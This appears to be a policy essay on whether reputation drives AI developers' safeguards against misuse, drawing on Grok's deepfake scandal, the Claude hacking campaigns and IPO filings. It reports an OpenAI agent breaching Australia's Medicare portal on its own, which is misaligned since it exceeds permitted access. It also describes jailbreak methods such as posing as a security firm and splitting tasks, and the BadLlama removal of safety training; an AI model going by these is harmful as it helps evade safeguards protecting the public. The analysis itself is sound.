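Grok is the chatbot of xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023. It is available in its own app, on its website, and on X, the social network Musk also controls. On X, a user could tag Grok's account under a stranger's photo and ask it to show the woman in a bikini, and the account would post the result publicly. Reporters had described such requests by May 2025. An employee who worked on the image generator told Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin (*Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*) that Grok complied with about 90% of requests to undress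 someone.

Just before Christmas, xAI added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including other people's. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images between 29 December and 8 January, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

| Date | What xAI and X did | What others did |
|---|---|---|
| 23–24 December 2025 | Added the "Edit Image" button | |
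| 28 December | Began to investigate; posted an apology from Grok's account for a picture of two young girls | |
| 2 January 2026 | | French ministers reported the images to prosecutors |
| 5 January | | Ofcom, the British regulator, demanded an explanation by 9 January |
| 6 January | Announced $20 billion from investors in xAI | |
| 8 January | Blocked such pictures on Grok's public account and limited its image-making to paying subscribers | |
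| 10–11 January | | Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok |
| 12 January | | Ofcom opened an investigation |
| 14 January | Extended the block to Grok's app, its website and the chatbot inside X | California opened an investigation |
| 15–16 January | | Canada opened an investigation; the Philippines blocked Grok |
| 21 January – 1 February | | All three countries restored access |
| 26 January | | The European Commission opened an investigation |
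| 3 February | | French police searched X's offices in Paris |
| 19 March | Restricted Grok's main image tool to paying subscribers | |
| 11 June | | Canada's privacy commissioner found that both companies had broken the law |
| 14 October | | Ofcom began deciding whether X had broken the law |

Most of the detail about the companies' response comes from the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026). X and xAI told the commissioner that they learned of the problem on 28 December, but they did not introduce their first technical block until 8 January. The 3 million images date from almost exactly that period, so each day of delay added roughly 270,000 images.

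The block seems to have worked fairly well at first, which makes the delay harder to excuse. AI Forensics, a non-profit in Paris, found people in minimal clothing in more than half of the Grok images it sampled in late December, and in close to 10% by the middle of January. But reporters could still get such pictures from the chatbot in early February, and IBTimes UK published *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) in June. X told the Canadian commissioner that it had cut "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by about half. The commissioner replied that nobody outside the company knew the original number, and xAI said it had no reliable way to count such images in its own app.

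Safety staff at X repeatedly warned managers that the tools could produce illegal images of children and celebrities, according to Siddiqui and colleagues, and a post about the undressing of real women drew more than 27 million views in June 2025. X's and xAI's formal risk assessments reflected little of this. In one, xAI rated the occasional sexualised deepfake a "low" risk and did not separately consider the account that posted them in public. X had also sent the European Union three yearly reports on the risks of its service. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that none assessed Grok and that one called the spread of child abuse images a "low risk item".

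Siddiqui and colleagues describe how xAI had relaxed its limits in order to grow. Musk championed a measure of the seconds people spent talking to Grok, and the company released flirtatious companions and rolled back restrictions on sexual material. For most of 2025 its safety team had two or three people, while OpenAI and other competitors had dozens. So the managers could foresee the harm, but apparently did not expect it to damage the company much.

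### Did the scandal bring in customers?

Grok's share of the American market rose from 14% in December to 17.8% in January, according to data from the research firm Apptopia cited in Reuters' *Musk's AI chatbot Grok gains US market share amid sexualized images backlash*. Those figures seem to leave out smaller chatbots, since the shares of ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Grok add up to 100%. *Grok Is Gaining on ChatGPT and Gemini* (Kantrowitz, 2026) reported a rise from 12.0% to 15.2%, based on Apptopia's count of daily users of chatbot apps in general. On either measure, Grok's share grew by about 27% in a month. Downloads rose from around 500,000 a day in late December to nearly a million in early January, and by the start of February Grok ranked sixth among free iPhone apps in the United States, according to The Independent.

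An analyst at the research firm Emarketer told Reuters that promotion on X was probably the biggest reason for Grok's growth. X puts Grok on its main menu and includes better versions of it in some subscriptions. That could explain much of the climb during 2025, when Grok gained about 1.1 percentage points a month on the figures Reuters used. It explains January's gain of 3.8 points less well, because X had been promoting Grok all along. The new button did strengthen that promotion by sending people from X to Grok's own website. But the button also made undressing people easier, so promotion on X and demand for the pictures partly overlap as explanations.

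Publicity probably helped too. Some people will have seen Grok in the news and downloaded it out of curiosity or to check the reports, and xAI was promoting a new model at the same time. The figures show that Grok gained more American users than it lost to disgust, if it lost any, but not how many of the newcomers wanted to use it to undress people in images.

Downloads of Grok's app fell from more than 20 million in January to 8.3 million in April. This is weak evidence of a delayed punishment for the scandal, because downloads count new users and not those who leave, and January's curiosity was bound to fade. In March xAI had also stopped offering its main image tool for free. If that put people off, the fall shows what a developer loses by restricting its product (C in the yearly test) and is little guide to what it loses from a scandal (L).

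Investors showed no alarm. xAI's $20 billion funding round closed in the middle of the scandal, although investors must have agreed to most of the terms beforehand. In early February, Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, bought xAI in a deal that valued it at $250 billion. Musk controlled both companies, so that price doesn't show how much outsiders thought the scandal had reduced xAI's value.

Prosecutors in Paris suspected that someone had orchestrated the controversy to raise the value of X and xAI before a stock-market listing, and they alerted American authorities (Petrequin, 2026, *French prosecutors summon Elon Musk over X’s alleged “complicity”*). They have not proved this, and the US Justice Department reportedly refused to help them, calling the case an attempt to regulate an American business through prosecution. The suspicion is plausible only because notoriety and growth had coincided.

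xAI may have escaped a penalty partly because it had never sold Grok as a careful product. It advertised Grok as edgier and less restricted than other chatbots, so users who came for that had little reason to feel betrayed. Most of the people in the pictures were women and girls, while 82% of Grok's weekly users were male, according to Kantrowitz, so the typical user was unlikely to become a victim. In this respect they resemble the drivers who preferred a lenient garage, although most Grok users presumably never asked for such a picture.

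Competitors may also have drawn a lesson. Kantrowitz noted that OpenAI was planning an "adult mode" for ChatGPT, and expected AI companies to find such features harder to resist once they had to report their growth to shareholders every quarter. Erotic conversation between consenting adults is not misuse, but a company that offers it has to work harder to keep real people and children out of it.

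### Who made xAI act?

Apple probably had more power over xAI than any group of users. The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store* recounts a letter in which Apple told three senators what it had done privately that January. Apple checked new versions of the X and Grok apps and decided that X had largely fixed its violations but Grok had not. It rejected Grok's update and warned that it might remove the app, according to the letter quoted in MacTech's *Apple threatened to remove Grok from the App Store over sexualized deepfakes* (2026). Apple approved a later version of Grok after further changes.

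If Apple had carried out its threat to remove Grok from its App Store, Grok would have been cut off from new iPhone customers all at once, which no boycott could do. Apple has its own reputation to protect, and its store rules already banned the abusive material, so the threat was partly a reputational penalty that reached xAI through a business partner. But Apple kept the threat secret until April. Meanwhile, Grok stayed in the store, and campaigners accused Apple and Google of profiting from the abuse.

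Governments were the other source of pressure, and the dates suggest that it mattered. The first restriction came a day before Ofcom's deadline. The second came after two countries had cut off access, on the same day that California opened its investigation. The wording of the second restriction also suggests that legal pressure mattered. Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act* quotes X's announcement that Grok would no longer create images of "real people in bikinis, underwear and similar attire" in places where the law forbids them. A company worried mainly about its reputation would have wanted to stop the images everywhere, but Siddiqui and colleagues found that Americans could still make them in the Grok app after the announcement.

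The national blocks were imposed quickly but were brief. *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds* (Ng and Tarigan, 2026) reported on the first two. Indonesia's block lasted 22 days, Malaysia's 12 and the Philippines' five. All three governments restored access after the companies promised or introduced new safeguards.

Formal penalties have been much slower. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater (Ofcom, 2026). But in February it decided that xAI was outside its jurisdiction, leaving only X under investigation (Digital Policy Alert, 2026). It had still not ruled by mid-October, though X had tightened its age checks by then (The News International, *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content*, 2026). The European Commission's case was also still open in early December, when an EU ban on "nudification"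 tools took effect. Canada's privacy commissioner reached a verdict in five months but cannot impose fines, and used the case to ask for that power. The commissioner also recommended that the companies suspend the image tool until they could show that their safeguards worked. They declined but agreed to yearly outside audits.

After the scandal, xAI advertised new safety jobs, including one for an engineer to build systems that detect abuse. That is a real change, but xAI made it while Apple and investigators in several countries were demanding improvements, and while xAI's share of users was rising.

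### Claude and the Pentagon

A few weeks later, many chatbot users did act on principle, this time rewarding Anthropic for refusing a demand from the US Defense Department. Anthropic had a contract with the department worth up to $200 million over two years, but would not let it use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. The department wanted permission for every lawful use. It said it planned neither such surveillance nor such weapons, and that a supplier should not decide what the military may do within the law. The dispute was therefore partly about whether these two uses would count as misuse.

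On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, which could also stop military contractors from using Claude in their work for his department. OpenAI announced an agreement with the department that night.

Customers responded within a day. Claude became the top free app in Apple's American store on 28 February. Sensor Tower, which tracks apps, found that Americans deleted ChatGPT almost four times as often that day as the day before. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon admitted that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and the company added more explicit language against domestic surveillance.

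Users responded quickly partly because a similar product was available, its maker had publicly refused what the other company seemed to accept, and deleting an app takes seconds. Concern for strangers was only one possible motive, since many of those who switched may have feared surveillance themselves or disliked the president. The one-day jump in deletions also started from a low base, and deleting an app does not cancel a subscription. Claude was already gaining popularity, helped by a Super Bowl advertisement earlier that month.

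To replace a contract worth $100 million a year, Anthropic would need about 420,000 new subscribers paying $20 a month, a number that a popular chatbot could plausibly gain. But the larger risk was to its other business. Its finance chief told a court that the government's actions could reduce the company's 2026 revenue by hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, because other customers also did business with the military. Replacing $2 billion would take more than 8 million new subscribers.

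A federal judge in California suspended the government's measures in late March, but an appeals court in Washington refused in April to suspend a related designation. Anthropic's annualised revenue passed $30 billion that month, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025. Most of the growth came from businesses that wanted Claude for programming and other work, so it is little evidence of how many customers were paying because of Anthropic's principles. Anthropic also could not have counted on that growth when it refused. Smith & Wesson lost its private customers by accepting safeguards, whereas Anthropic kept its private customers but lost its most powerful public one. A smaller company with the same principles might not have survived that loss.

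### A banned user in Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people, most of them at a school, in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had closed an account belonging to the killer in June 2025, after its monitoring flagged conversations about gun violence. About a dozen employees discussed how to respond, and some wanted to tell the police. The company decided not to because it saw no credible and imminent plan to hurt anyone. It contacted the police after the shooting, and the public learned about the closed account from the *Wall Street Journal* on 20 February.

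Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI's representatives to Ottawa. Within a week of the newspaper report, the company had promised to alert the police in more cases, set up a direct contact with the Canadian police and look harder for banned users who come back. It acknowledged that it would have reported the killer's account under its new rules, and that the killer had opened a second account. OpenAI's employees had debated the problem eight months earlier, but the company changed its rules only after the newspaper reported it.

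There is little evidence that the Tumbler Ridge scandal hurt OpenAI commercially. On 27 February the company announced $110 billion of new investment and said that ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users. But as with xAI, investors had negotiated for months and could hardly have priced in a week-old scandal. A wave of users deleted ChatGPT the next day, after OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon, and it is impossible to tell from the figures how much of their anger was over Tumbler Ridge and how much was over the agreement.

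Concern for its reputation also gave OpenAI reasons both for and against reporting violent conversations to the police. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and worst moods, and a company that often passes conversations to the police will frighten customers who have done nothing wrong. Most violent talk leads to no violence, so a lower threshold for reporting means many needless police visits. Closing the account posed less risk to OpenAI's reputation. It upset one customer and removed the conversation from OpenAI's service, but it did not reduce the danger of violence.

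Families of the victims have since sued OpenAI, and several states have sued over a wider set of harms. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, published by Tech Policy Press, reported that eight state attorneys general sued on 14 October 2026, following Florida in June. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe when it was not, that the chatbot encouraged delusions and gave dangerous medical advice, and that it assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says its protections for young people lead the industry. Most of the allegations concern harm to ChatGPT's own users, which gives customers a selfish reason to care. Only the claims about violence against others concern misuse. But the cases could force OpenAI to hand over internal records, and the public may then learn about other accounts it closed without telling anyone.

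### Hackers who used Claude

Anthropic has revealed several crimes committed with its AI model, Claude. In August 2025 it reported that a criminal had used Claude to break into at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms. In November it described a spying campaign against about 30 companies and government agencies, which it attributed to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The hackers told Claude that they worked for a security firm testing its clients' defences, and split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless. Claude then did 80% to 90% of the work, and the hackers broke into a few of their targets.

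Anthropic noticed the hacking campaign in mid-September. Over the next ten days it closed the hackers' accounts as it identified them and warned affected organisations. It published a report on the campaign on 13 November. It also improved its methods for detecting such attacks.

Anthropic did not visibly lose customers afterwards. A business that pays Anthropic for help with programming would be no safer from Chinese spies if it changed supplier, and the report may even have made Anthropic look vigilant. But some security researchers complained that the report lacked the technical details others would need to check its account or look for the same attackers, and suspected that it was partly an advertisement for Claude's abilities.

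The episode suggests that a developer risks little by openly admitting attacks on strangers, because its customers will hardly punish it. Their indifference also weakens its motive to prevent these attacks.

### Who can tell which model a criminal used?

People could tell that Grok had made the pictures on X because they appeared under its name. The spying campaign had no such label, so a victim might have noticed the intrusion without knowing that Claude had carried out most of it.

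| Evidence | Who has it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The product's name on the result | Everyone | Pictures posted by Grok's account |
| Conversations on the developer's servers | The developer, and courts or police who demand them | The spying campaign; the account in the Tumbler Ridge case |
| Conversations that the attacker left lying around | Whoever finds them | An attack on Mexican government agencies |
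| Requests to a model written into malicious software | Researchers who take the software apart | LameHug, a spying program |
| The style of a letter or a piece of code | In practice, nobody with any certainty | Most fraud |

Whether the misuse in the middle rows comes to light depends on luck. Gambit Security, an Israeli company, found conversations in which a hacker had used Claude to help steal about 150 gigabytes of data from Mexican agencies in December 2025 and January 2026. Bloomberg reported the findings in February, and Anthropic said it had investigated and closed the accounts, though some of the agencies denied that anyone had broken in. The LameHug malware, which Ukrainian officials found in July 2025, sent requests through a public website to Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. If its makers had run Qwen on their own computer, LameHug would not have sent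 requests to that website for anyone to see.

For most attacks, then, only the developer could name the model, so outsiders learn which model was used only if the developer both catches the attacker and says so publicly. Suppose a developer detects 40% of the serious attacks made with its model and publicises one in five of those. If nobody else finds out, the chance of attribution (a) is 8%. In the hypothetical case where a developer would pay up to $400 million a year to prevent a frequent scandal, that chance was 80%. At 8%, the developer would pay only up to $40 million. The developer also influences the chance of attribution itself, because it decides how hard to look for attacks and how many to publicise.

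Open-weight models make attribution even harder. When criminals run a copy themselves, the developer has no record of their requests and no accounts to close. Open-weight models also protect companies that host their own models from blame. If a victim suspects that a company's chatbot wrote the code used in an attack, the company can reply that an open-weight model might have written it instead.

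Resellers buy accounts in bulk or steal them from real customers, then let other people use the model through them. The developer can still read the requests, but those from dozens of people are mixed together under the name of the reseller or the victim. If the developer closes the account, the reseller loses only one of many. Identity checks also fail, because the person who passed the check is not the person sending the requests.

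Attackers seem to be making more use of both cheap open models and illegally resold access. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* reported in November 2026 that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" in such attacks since September. Attackers were combining automated tools with one or the other. The agency added that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not new in kind, and that ordinary good security would stop nearly all of them. That is reassuring for organisations that can defend themselves, but it doesn't help anyone identify which model was used, and without that the developer's reputation is not at risk.

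### Why a developer might keep quiet

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed separately in 1981 that a seller may be unable to profit from hiding bad news. If buyers know that every seller has the facts about its own product, they will assume the worst of any seller that says nothing. The seller with the best record therefore discloses it, then the second best does the same, and so on until only the worst is silent.

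The argument fails when buyers cannot tell whether a seller has anything to report, as is the case with AI misuse. A developer may be silent because nobody used its model to attack anyone, because it never looked, or because it looked and did not publish what it found, and customers cannot tell which. A company that monitors its users carefully will find more crimes than a careless competitor, and if it publishes them all, its product will appear more dangerous.

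The dates in these cases fit that worry, though there are only a few of them.

| Case | Developer knew | Public knew | Who revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok's pictures | By 28 December 2025, and from staff warnings before that | At once | Anyone who used X |
| Account in the Tumbler Ridge case | June 2025 | 20 February 2026 | A newspaper |
| Chinese spying campaign | Mid-September 2025 | 13 November 2025 | Anthropic |

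Companies sometimes stayed silent for reasons other than self-interest. OpenAI had privacy grounds for not publicising what one user had typed, and Anthropic needed time to trace the spies and warn their victims. But the public reacted immediately only to the case that everybody could see.

An incident that was not misuse gives further evidence on disclosure. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, acting on its own rather than being used by a criminal, broke into an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the Australian government did not hear of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

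The national government harmed in this case waited about three months to be told, even though it had its own security agencies and the power to restrict OpenAI's business. The delay does not prove that OpenAI hid anything, since a company may take weeks to discover what one of its agents has done. A pensioner who loses her savings to a fraudulent letter written with AI has no security agencies and no power over the developer, which is unlikely to notify her.

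A legal duty to report serious misuse would help with the cases that developers know about. On its own, it would also give them a reason to monitor less, because they would have to report only the misuse they detected. The duty would therefore have to come with a minimum standard of monitoring and inspectors who can check the records. These measures would not cover a criminal who runs an open-weight model on a home computer.

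## What AI developers tell investors and how their safeguards differ

A developer can usually keep quiet about the misuse of its models, but it has less freedom once it offers shares to the public. US law then requires it to tell investors what could hurt the business, and investors can sue if it misleads them. SpaceX, which owns Grok's developer, xAI, filed its prospectus in the spring of 2026. Anthropic published its own on 26 October.

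### What the two companies told investors

Anthropic devoted 93 of the 335 pages in its SEC filing to risks, while SpaceX used 38 pages (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). Anthropic said its business would suffer if bad actors did damage with its models or if its safeguards failed to stop them. It admitted that those safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented" (ABC News, 2026, *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk*). It added that its most capable models had shown abilities that could help people make chemical or biological weapons.

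The company also told investors that a serious incident involving "any frontier AI" could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation, even if its own models were not at fault. The Volkswagen scandal similarly hurt other German carmakers' reputations among American buyers.

A catastrophe might also be too large to insure. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, quotes the warning that any single insurer, and "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", may lack the capacity to cover one. Zeballos-Roig (2026), in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, reported that Anthropic's current policies may not cover one sufficiently either. An insurer that would pay for only a small part of such a loss has less reason to inspect the developer's safeguards.

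Anthropic gets a large part of its revenue from a few customers, including Microsoft and SpaceX, and a few sales channels. One large customer could therefore punish it faster than a boycott by individual users could, much as Apple put more pressure on xAI than Grok's users did. The prospectus doesn't show whether such a customer would leave over harm to strangers.

Losing any customer would hurt Anthropic more because of its commitments to computing suppliers. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, puts these commitments at $750 billion, about 11 years of revenue at the rate of the third quarter of 2026, when Anthropic took in $16.8 billion. Some of the contracts require minimum payments whatever the demand, while customers can cut their use fairly quickly. If a customer pays $100 million a year and the computing to serve it costs $70 million, a developer that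 can cancel the computing loses $30 million a year when the customer leaves. A developer that must pay for the computing anyway loses the full $100 million, unless it finds another buyer. Fixed commitments therefore give a developer more reason to avoid scandals, but also more reason to avoid filters that drive customers away.

Anthropic described one case in which a safeguard had come to threaten its reputation. It told investors that its dispute with the Pentagon over the limits on Claude's use could cause "significant reputational harm" however the lawsuits ended, and that customers might delay purchases, go elsewhere or demand extra protection in their contracts. A district court largely sided with the company in August, but in September a divided appeals court upheld Anthropic's designation as a supply-chain risk, and the company asked the full court to rehear the case.

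Anthropic warned that additional safety testing could weaken its competitive position, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). The company also conceded that its models might improve faster than it could develop and check safety measures for them.

SpaceX disclosed allegations that people had already used its AI products to make sexual images of children and of adults who had not consented. It warned that inquiries into the allegations could lead to lawsuits and to "loss of access to certain markets, which has occurred in the past", as quoted in The Star's *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026). SpaceX also singled out Grok's "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes, which have fewer filters. PC Gamer's *SpaceX has listed Grok's spicy mode as a risk* quotes its warning of "user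 or advertiser backlash" and of limits on selling the product "through certain partners".

SpaceX said in its amended filing, the *S-1/A*, that offensive content on X could drive away users and damage the brand. Advertisers on X seldom make long-term commitments, so they can leave quickly. SpaceX also said that it had fewer customers for its AI products than some competitors did.

### What a warning is worth

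These passages are weak evidence of how either company behaves. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *SpaceX Warns Probes Into xAI Could Limit Market Access* points out that companies list risks because the law requires it and because it protects them from later lawsuits, and that a listed outcome need not be likely. Lawyers also have reason to include doubtful risks, since leaving one out may do more harm than adding a needless paragraph. Anthropic's warnings run to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's 2012 prospectus, but this doesn't show that Anthropic is four times as worried or careful.

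A company can warn investors about a risk without changing course, as SpaceX did with Grok. In March 2026, Elon Musk defended Grok's image tool by saying that it allowed anything allowed in an R-rated film. A few weeks later, the company told investors that it might lose users, partners and markets because of Grok's permissive modes. Its managers had foreseen this risk and apparently thought the modes were worth it.

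The money a company sets aside for losses is better evidence of what it expects than its written warnings are. *SpaceX Listed Grok's 'Spicy' Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing* reports that by December 2025 SpaceX had set aside $530 million for possible litigation losses, partly over Grok's sexualised images. American accounting rules require a company to do this when it considers a loss probable and can estimate it. The sum is about 0.2% of the $250 billion at which SpaceX bought xAI, and 0.03% of the $1.75 trillion valuation it hoped for at listing. It covers only legal claims, some of them unrelated to Grok, so it does not show how many customers the company expected to lose.

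A prospectus can omit information investors want. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* describes a letter in which SOC Investment Group complained that SpaceX had not mentioned Musk's statement that xAI was "being rebuilt from the foundations up" after staff departures. SpaceX still raised $75 billion in the offering.

Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, criticizes investor filings for covering harm to outsiders only when it might hurt the company, and proposes a separate "Public Risk Statement" on harm to everyone else. Anthropic already has a similar duty because it is a public benefit corporation, and Delaware law requires such companies to report periodically on how they have served the people their conduct affects. Chakravorti finds that Anthropic's reports so far describe its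 efforts but not the results.

That narrowness makes the two filings useful here, because they show which losses the companies' lawyers considered possible. Both filings mention losing customers, but most of their specific warnings about misuse concern courts, regulators and business partners.

### Do developers with more to lose protect more?

If brand reputation drives safeguards, developers with more reputation to lose should have better safeguards. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, asks independent experts to grade developers on their safety practices. These are the overall grades from its December 2025 *AI Safety Index*.

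| Developer | Grade | What it had to lose |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | Business customers whom it courts by stressing safety |
| OpenAI | C+ | The best-known chatbot |
| Google DeepMind | C | The good name of a parent worth trillions of dollars |
| xAI | D | Users who wanted a less restricted chatbot |
| Z.ai | D | Users of cheap, mostly open-weight models |
| Meta | D | Billions of users and more than $1 trillion in market value |
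| DeepSeek | D | Users of cheap, open-weight models |
| Alibaba | D− | A large shopping and cloud business |

Company size predicts these grades poorly, since Meta was worth several times as much as Anthropic and did much worse. The grades fit better if "more to lose" means more profit that depends on customers believing the developer is careful. A bank that chose Claude partly for its safety would have a reason to leave if Claude proved unsafe, whereas Meta's users were on Facebook and Instagram for their friends. But causation could also run the other way, since founders who care about safety are likely to advertise it.

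Eight companies are too few to distinguish between these explanations. The grades depend partly on what developers publish, so a developer can score higher by being more open as well as by being more careful. The institute also campaigns for slower AI development.

Direct tests avoid some of these problems. In 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, tested models from DeepSeek. When testers used a common jailbreak, the most secure DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. The agency has an interest in promoting American AI, but bias alone is unlikely to explain a gap that wide. The UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests models before and after release, found in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that safeguards differed greatly between developers, and that more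 capable models did not necessarily have stronger safeguards.

Companies differ as much in how they follow through on promises to governments. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on what they had publicly done to keep pledges made in 2023 and 2024. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 53%. The average for protecting model parameters against theft was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Customers can't see that kind of security, so companies motivated by reputation would be likely to neglect it. But a company may have good security and not disclose it, because a public description would help thieves.

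### Are visible harms better guarded?

Reputation should also produce the strongest safeguards against harms that people notice and can trace to a developer. The table compares this prediction with findings from testers, reporters and developers.

| Kind of misuse | Can people see and trace it? | Safeguards predicted | Safeguards found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual pictures of real people | Yes, if the product's name is on them | Strong | Very weak at xAI until January 2026 |
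| Fraudulent messages | They see the loss but not the model | Weak | Weak |
| Hacking | They may see the attack but can seldom trace it | Weak | Mixed, with some costly restrictions |
| Biological weapons | There is no known attack to trace | Weak | The strongest |

Fraud is the only misuse that clearly fits. In 2025 Reuters and the Harvard researcher Fred Heiding got well-known chatbots to write deceptive emails aimed at older people, then sent some of them to 108 volunteers. About 11% clicked on a link.

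Safeguards against hacking have become stricter than predicted. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws, from general release and offered it to selected organisations that maintain important software. Anthropic gave up sales by doing this, but the decision also brought the model's abilities a great deal of publicity. The hacking abilities that such safeguards restrict have also grown. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that two OpenAI models, with their safeguards switched off, had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, although the network had no active defenders and a setup error had given the models extra access.

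Safeguards against biological weapons are the clearest evidence against the prediction. The UK institute's experts have bypassed the safeguards of every system they tested, but the time they needed to do so for biological misuse rose from about ten minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart. The institute also found that safeguards were stronger against biological misuse than against other harmful requests.

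Cost is part of the explanation. Suppose a developer spends $10 billion a year on the computing needed to serve its customers. A filter that adds 1% to that bill costs $100 million. The hypothetical firm described earlier would buy it, because that firm would pay up to $250 million to make a catastrophe slightly less likely. Anthropic's early version added 23.7%, which would have cost almost $2.4 billion for the same protection, more than nine times what the firm would pay. Yet Anthropic started building its filters when they were that expensive. A company motivated only by expected profit would have done so only if it was confident that the cost would fall.

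Outside testing could also explain why developers work hard on the dangers that official testers examine most closely. Nobody can observe an attack that a filter prevented, but a government institute can report that its experts got past the filter within hours. That report can embarrass the developer before any harm occurs, while there is still time to fix the filter. If so, the theory needs amending, because reputational pressure depends on whether outsiders can see a safeguard fail, which they sometimes can even when the harm itself is invisible.

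Neither explanation accounts for why some developers could have used similar filters and did not, or why xAI was slow to stop pictures that millions of people could see. The founders' beliefs probably explain more of the difference between developers than the visibility of the harm does.

### Models that anyone can copy

Concern for reputation can do least to prevent misuse when a developer publishes its model's parameters, because other people can then remove the safety training. In 2023, Gade, Lermen and colleagues reported in *BadLlama* that they had done this to one of Meta's open-weight models for less than $200, while keeping its general abilities.

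In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built a sturdier safeguard by leaving texts about dangerous biology out of a model's training data. Later attempts to teach the model the subject were far less successful than with models protected by earlier methods, and its unrelated abilities did not suffer. It could still use dangerous information that a user supplied. Developers apply the method before release, which suits open-weight models, but they have to pay for it without ever being able to show that it stopped anyone.

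OpenAI took unusual care before it published open-weight models in August 2025. It postponed the release to run more safety tests and assessed how dangerous a malicious user could make the models, concluding that they fell short of its threshold for high risk. A company with a famous name and a profitable closed product has more reason to do this than a newcomer known mainly for cheap models. OpenAI's caution is the best support in this area for the first prediction, though it is a single case.

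The UK institute estimated in 2025 that open-weight models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. A filter on a closed model may therefore keep a dangerous ability from criminals for less than a year, until an open-weight model offers the same help. The filter protects the developer's reputation for longer. If a terrorist uses another company's model, the victims are no better off, but the first developer avoids blame that would have fallen on it alone. Concern for its reputation can therefore lead a developer to keep paying for a filter that mainly sends criminals to other models. That concern gives the developer little reason to help make those models safer.

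### Convictions, recruitment and laws

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because of disagreements about safety, and they have kept the power to act on their views. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as letting them run the company more or less indefinitely through a special class of share. With the employees' votes, they can also overrule the trust meant to protect the company's mission. Ordinary shareholders could not easily force such founders to drop or adopt a safeguard. Musk had similar power at xAI and used it to loosen Grok's restrictions.

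Employees' convictions are harder to separate from reputation, because a developer that disappoints its staff may lose them. Employees are also best placed to punish neglect of safeguards. Unlike customers, the engineers who tested a model know how well it resists a patient expert's attempts to misuse it, and competitors are keen to hire them. SpaceX told investors that a tight labour market had made it harder to recruit qualified people, particularly for its AI business.

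Staff can also object publicly. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* recounts that a researcher left Anthropic in September 2026, warning that the leading laboratories were "gambling with our lives". A colleague then put the chance of human extinction from AI above 10%. Anthropic has the strongest reputation for safety, but it may have been more exposed to such criticism because it hires people who take these dangers seriously. If fear of losing researchers helps explain the strong biological safeguards, then reputation does motivate those safeguards, but through a few thousand experts rather than customers.

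Laws may also help explain the companies' safeguards, but the timing limits this explanation. Anthropic and OpenAI both introduced stricter biological safeguards between May and July 2025, before California's governor signed SB 53, the state's law on frontier AI, that September. The law took effect in January 2026. The companies may have acted in anticipation of it, but they had promised such measures in their own policies well before then.

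SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, protects employees who report dangers, and gives developers 15 days to report critical incidents. Its penalties reach $1 million per violation, or 0.0002% of the value of a $500 billion company. That sum alone is too small to deter such a company, so the law has to work mainly by making it easier to discover neglect and prove that a developer broke its promises. The law could also lead developers to promise less in their frameworks. Illinois went further in July 2026 by requiring yearly independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. In the European Union, fines for developers of general-purpose models can reach 3% of worldwide revenue, or $1.5 billion for a company with revenue of $50 billion.

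### Testing a safety brand

Anthropic depends more on a reputation for safety than any of its competitors, so its conduct is the best test of how far such a reputation motivates safeguards. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, it promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026, it dropped the commitment to pause even if its competitors did not.

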